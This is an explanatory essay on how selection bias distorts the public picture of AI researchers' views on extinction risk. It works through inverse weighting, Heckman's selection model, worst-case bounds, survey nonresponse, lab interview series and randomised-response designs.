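A viewer who suspects that pessimistic researchers are more likely than their colleagues to reach the public could try to allow for it, but that only works if the viewer knows how much more likely they are.

The subtraction itself is easy. Let *s* be the pessimists' share of the speakers and *k* the speaking ratio. Turning the selection formula around gives the pessimists' share of the field:

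*q* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

In the example with 1,000 researchers, 20 of the 36 speakers were pessimists, or 56%. That one observation fits very different fields, depending on the ratio:

| Speaking ratio | Pessimists' share of the field |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 1 | 56% |
| ½ | 71% |

Someone who watched all 36 interviews couldn't tell whether pessimists were a small minority or a large majority. More interviews wouldn't help, because 560 pessimists among 1,000 speakers would fit the same four fields. The answer depends on the speaking ratio, which nobody has measured.

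An analyst who could measure the ratio directly would already know *q*. The ratio compares the share of pessimists who speak with the share of other researchers who do, so measuring it requires knowing how many pessimists stay silent. One alternative is to measure the ratio at a single lab and assume that it is similar elsewhere. Another is to take *q* from a survey and calculate the ratio from it.

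In a rough attempt at the second method, the result depends heavily on which survey is used. Of eleven well-known people with published estimates, from LeCun to Yampolskiy, five give 25% or more. About 26% of machine-learning authors gave estimates that high, which implies a speaking ratio of about 2.4. At the February 2026 meeting of safety leaders, at least half did, which implies a ratio of 0.8 or less. Neither ratio is very reliable, because the eleven weren't all answering the same question and are a convenient sample of public voices, not a full count.

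The ratio can also change quickly. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi credits Coxon with setting off a "preference cascade", in which people reveal opinions they had kept to themselves after others do. If the number of pessimists speaking in the example doubled and the number of other speakers stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 5 to 10 and pessimists would make up 40 of 56 speakers. An analyst who kept using 5 would conclude that a third of the field were pessimists, when the true share was still a fifth.

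### Weighting the speakers

Survey statisticians often correct for uneven selection by giving more weight to people who were less likely to be included. Each person's weight is one divided by their chance of being included. In the example, each pessimist had a 10% chance of speaking and so stands for 10 researchers, while each of the others had a 2% chance and stands for 50. The 20 pessimists who spoke then represent 200 researchers and the 16 others represent 800, which matches the actual field.

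Weighting each speaker by the inverse of their chance of speaking publicly requires knowing that chance, and nobody does. In practice an analyst would estimate it from visible traits such as employer and rank. In the earlier example, two labs had 100 safety researchers each, and 20% spoke publicly at the first and 2% at the second. Each speaker from the first lab would therefore count as 5 people and each speaker from the second as 50.

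Weighting by employer can correct for one lab being stricter than another, but not for pessimists being more likely to speak than their colleagues at the same lab. If 50 of the first lab's 100 researchers are pessimists, and 15 of them speak along with 5 of their calmer colleagues, the weighted figures would show 75 pessimists there instead of 50. The method assumes that, among researchers the analyst can't tell apart, those who speak hold the same views as those who don't, which is more or less the point in dispute for AI risk.

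Large weights also make the estimate unstable. In the original example, 30% of the two labs' researchers were pessimists. Half of the first lab's 20 speakers were pessimists, and only two people spoke from the second lab. If neither of those two was a pessimist, the weighted estimate for the two labs combined would be 25%, and if one was, it would be 50%. Weighting can't correct for a lab that lets nobody speak, because none of its staff appear in the data.

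### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman worked on a similar problem with wages. Economists wanted to know what women in general could earn, but they could observe pay only for women who had jobs, and those women weren't a random sample.

Applied to AI researchers, his model has two equations. One describes how ready a researcher is to speak, based on things like her employer's rules plus an unobserved part *u*, and the other describes her opinion, based on things like her specialism plus an unobserved part *e*. The public hears her opinion only if her readiness passes a certain level. If *u* and *e* tend to be high in the same people, researchers who are unusually worried for their type also tend to be unusually ready to talk.

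Let *ρ* be the correlation between *u* and *e*, and *σ* the standard deviation of *e*, which measures how widely opinions vary among researchers who look alike. If both unobserved parts follow a bell curve, the average speaker is more worried than the average comparable researcher by

*ρ* × *σ* × *λ*

where *λ*, called the inverse Mills ratio, grows as speaking becomes rarer. It is about 0.8 when half of a group speaks and about 2.2 when 36 in 1,000 do. With a modest correlation of 0.3, the 36 speakers would on average be about two thirds of a standard deviation more worried than the field. If worried people hold back, *ρ* is negative and the speakers are calmer than the field.

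To estimate *ρ*, the analyst needs something that affects whether people speak but not what they think. Ideally, a lab's press office would approve interview requests at random. If the average speaker became less worried as more people got permission, the first to volunteer must have been the more worried ones. If the average didn't change, opinion had little to do with who volunteered.

No lab is known to run such a lottery, and the natural substitutes are poor. Anthropic has looser rules on speech than most labs, but its staff may also have been more worried when they joined, so a comparison with OpenAI couldn't separate the effects of the two differences. Without a good substitute, the model depends heavily on the assumption that estimates of doom follow a bell curve. They don't fit one well, because they bunch at round numbers and can't go below zero or above 100%. Converting them to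 odds and taking logarithms would remove the limits but not the bunching, and an estimate of zero has no logarithm.

### Worst-case bounds

A third method, associated with the economist Charles Manski, makes no assumptions about the people who didn't reply and works out what the data alone can rule out. If a survey has a median estimate of 10% and a response rate of one in ten, roughly like the latest AI Impacts survey, then out of every 1,000 people invited, 100 reply and about 50 give an estimate of 10% or more.

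The other 900 didn't answer, so their views are unknown. The share of all 1,000 who would answer 10% or more could be anywhere from 5% (50 people), if none of the 900 would, to 95% (950 people), if all of them would.

If nine in ten people invited to the AI Impacts survey didn't answer, we can't infer much about everyone invited from the survey's mean or median. The mean among those who answered was 18.3%, but the mean for everyone invited could be anything from about 2% to 92%. The median could be anything from 0% to 100%, because more than half of the answers are missing.

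The range for the share is 90 points wide because 90% of the people didn't reply. Inviting ten times as many people at the same response rate would leave it just as wide. The margin of error that pollsters usually quote doesn't include this uncertainty, because it covers only chance variation in who is sampled. Cybernews' online poll of 103 researchers, which Playtech reports ran for nine days in October 2026, found that almost 40% favoured slowing down. The margin would be about 9.5 points either way if the 103 were a random sample, but the error could be far larger if people who favour slowing down were more willing to take part.

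The bounds are useful even though nobody seriously believes that 900 researchers who didn't answer all think alike. They show how much of a survey's conclusion comes from its data and how much from an assumption about the nonrespondents.

### How much could opinion affect who answers?

A more practical approach is to set an upper limit on how much people's opinions could have affected their decision to reply. On an online forum, a critic of AI Impacts' 2023 survey called its response rate of about 15% too low to trust and pointed out that leading medical journals ask for 60% or more. The critic suspected that researchers with little interest in AI's dangers had not opened the survey.

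A defender asked how large the resulting error could be. About 40% of respondents had put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the inverted formula would cut that share to 0.4 / (0.4 + 3 × 0.6), or about 18%. But the defender thought a threefold effect was implausibly large.

The invitation described a survey about progress in AI, so people deciding whether to open it had little reason to think about extinction. Those who started rarely skipped questions. Response rates differed between groups, such as academics and industry staff or junior and senior authors, by a factor of at most about 1.5. It would be odd if opinions on risk affected whether people responded much more than their jobs did. The defender also thought that paying respondents gave unworried people a reason to take part.

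With a ratio of 1.5 in either direction, the true figure behind the 40% could be anywhere from about 31% to 50%. In the December 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the same adjustment produces a range of 41% to 61%. A threefold ratio widens that range to 26% to 76%, which is still much more informative than 5% to 95%.

The defender's reasoning is persuasive but has one weakness. Thomas Dietterich looked at the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he found many of them slanted towards doom. If a fair number of people opened the survey and left for the same reason, the bland invitation doesn't help much. A record of how many people left after opening the first page, and at which question, would help settle this.

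The critic proposed inviting perhaps 4,000 people and paying them $100 each. One of the organisers replied that they had tried $100 the year before and, if anything, it had lowered the response rate.

An anonymous survey probably gives a less distorted view of the field than a count of interviews does. Filling in a form takes a few minutes, nobody loses their job over it, and the answers don't have to interest an editor. Researchers' opinions are therefore less likely to affect whether they are included.

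### Twelve interviews from inside the labs

Palisade Research has published 12 interviews with lab insiders in a video series called "From Inside". The series is a good test of what anyone can learn from people who chose to speak. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and doesn't claim they are representative.

None of the three methods can turn these interviews into an estimate of what lab staff believe. Weighting requires knowing each person's chance of appearing, which depended on whom Palisade happened to know. Heckman's model requires a list of the people who did not appear. Worst-case bounds require neither, but with only a dozen people interviewed out of the roughly 26,000 staff that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have on LinkedIn, the share who hold a given view could be anywhere from almost none to almost all. Palisade could help a little by publishing how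 many people it approached and the reasons others gave for refusing.

Palisade's opinions may have affected who agreed to be interviewed. According to SMARTmania, Palisade broadly agrees with Coxon's warning, so an employee who thought the warning was nonsense might have expected the interview to be hostile, or at least a waste of time.

The series can show that certain opinions exist inside the labs. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. One sincere interview like his is enough to refute the claim that no experienced insider thinks extinction is likely, regardless of how Palisade found him. Showing that most insiders agree with him would require a different kind of evidence.

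The interviews also show that people with similar fears can make opposite career choices. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports Neel Nanda's explanation for staying at Google DeepMind. He would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger, and he expects the companies to keep building these systems with or without him. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. So outsiders can't assume that people who stay at a lab aren't worried about what it builds.

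Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of what she says, because the lab pays her. That's good advice, but it leaves open which way they should adjust, since a salary could lead someone to play down the danger or, if the marketing theory is right, to play it up.

News outlets made a further selection after the filming. Punto Informatico says Irving's coin-toss remark caused the most stir and that Nanda's 10% almost passes for moderate beside it, though that figure would sound terrifying in most other contexts. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* also features Nanda's estimate, and a reader who sees only the headline can't tell how many researchers are speaking or how they were chosen.

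### Counting heads and judging arguments

If the public hears mainly from the most pessimistic researchers, counting those voices won't show what researchers in general believe, but how they were selected doesn't affect whether their arguments are sound. Irving, for example, told Reuters that Amodei's call to slow the pace of development didn't go far enough. He thinks companies exaggerate how much the race is purely a coordination problem, since any of them could stop without waiting for the others.

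To judge Irving's argument, a listener has to ask what would happen if one lab stopped. Rivals might hire its staff and carry on with less care, or its example might make it easier for governments to restrain everyone else. The answer doesn't depend on how many of his former colleagues agree with him or how many people repeat his argument on camera.

The distinction is less clear when an argument depends on what the speaker has seen. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough. Outsiders can't check much of what he saw and have to take some of it on trust. Colleagues who saw more careful work may not have thought it worth writing about, and their silence could make the company look worse than it is.

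Counting departing critics as pessimists would also misclassify Robinson. thezvi, who is sympathetic to him, writes that Robinson isn't even that worried about existential risk and has more ordinary dangers in mind. Grouping him with Coxon would overstate the rate at which pessimists speak out.

Someone who hears only from worried researchers may miss a good objection. This is much easier to correct than a wrong impression of how many researchers are worried, because one capable sceptic can supply the objection, while estimating how many researchers agree with the sceptic requires a proper sample.

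### A full count of safety teams

The best way to narrow the bounds is to get nearly everyone to answer, which is realistic for a small group. Suppose the frontier labs gave an outside body, such as a university, the names of all 200 people on their safety teams, and 170 of them replied. If 68 of those were pessimists, the share of pessimists in the whole group would be between 34% and 49%, whatever the other 30 thought. Interviewers could then pick ten of the 30 at random and try hard to reach them, which would narrow the range further.

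The labs would have to cooperate and agree beforehand on who belongs to a safety team. Otherwise a company could leave out its most pessimistic people by not counting them as safety staff. The outside body would also have to avoid publishing results that reveal individual answers. For example, if a five-person team has one senior member, a table of answers by team and rank would expose that person's opinion.

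Someone may already be polling Anthropic's staff. In *AI #191*, thezvi relays a figure that 58% of them expect Claude to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2027. If that figure comes from an internal poll, the company could easily add a question about extinction, though employees might answer an outside body more frankly.

AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up, which channels they can use and how their employers evaluate concerns. The answers could help explain why some employees speak up more than others, which hardly any other research has tried to do.

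The survey answers won't show how common a concern is, because anyone at the six companies can respond and people with a grievance have the most reason to. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so AIWI may not be able to weight the answers by company.

AIWI also has to confirm that anonymous respondents work at a lab. It controls how people reach the survey, asks about trivia that only an insider would know, and checks for contradictory answers. It promises not to collect metadata, but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A nervous employee who notices this might not finish the survey.

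### Deniable answers

Some employees won't trust any promise of anonymity. Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects them even if their answers leak. In a simple version, each person privately tosses a coin before answering a yes-or-no question. Those who get heads say "yes" regardless of the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly.

The question could test Coxon's claim directly: "Have you ever let the public think you were less worried about extinction than you really were?" Suppose 400 employees take part and 260 say "yes". About 200 of those 260 got heads. The remaining 60 come from the roughly 200 people who got tails, so about 30% of staff have understated their fears. A manager who saw one employee's "yes" would learn little, since more than half of the people who said "yes" would have done so only because of the coin.

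The coin also makes the result less precise. With 400 people drawn at random, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, compared with 4.5 for a direct question. For a team of 30 it would be around 30 points, so the method suits a whole company better than a single team. It also fails if people who get heads won't say "yes" when it is untrue, and it doesn't correct for people who ignore the invitation.

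### Private and public answers from the same people

To learn whether researchers sound calmer in public than they feel, someone has to compare the same people's private and public statements. Journalists do this informally. Jasmine Sun, according to Qureshi's introduction to a podcast with her, has attended parties and conferences in Silicon Valley's AI circles and held off-the-record interviews there. This kind of reporting can reveal a lot about how people talk when nobody is quoting them, but readers can't check a reporter's impressions or find out whom the reporter didn't meet.

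The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* give a small measure of the gap. On 28 July 2026, 267 of its 1,134 signatories were anonymous, so almost a quarter of the people who agreed with a carefully mild letter weren't willing to say so under their own names. Only 70 signatories left a public comment. Anyone who judges the group by its most striking comments is relying on a selection from about 6% of it.

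A proper study would first ask each researcher for an anonymous estimate, with the event and date fixed, then compare it with what that person has said in public. The interview series *Big Picture AI Safety* is a useful precedent because its interviewers asked participants to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others, which makes it less likely that several answers repeat one influential person's opinion. But the questions changed as the interviews went on, so the answers aren't strictly comparable.

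Matching names to private answers would destroy the anonymity that makes the answers useful. Researchers could more simply leave out names and ask respondents what their own estimate is, whether they have addressed a wide public in the past year, and what estimate a listener would have taken away. Respondents may misjudge how they come across, so the researchers could separately show some public interviews to ordinary viewers and ask what they heard.

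Suppose 200 researchers answered a survey and 60 were pessimists. If 12 of the pessimists and 7 of the other 140 had spoken in public, pessimists would be four times as likely to have spoken and would make up 63% of the speakers, as people who think the public hears too much alarm would predict. But if only 5 of those 12 had let their worry show, the audience would have heard 5 alarmed people among 19, or 26%, close to the true share of 30%. The public would have a roughly accurate picture by accident, because worried researchers would be more likely to speak but would also tend to soften what they say.
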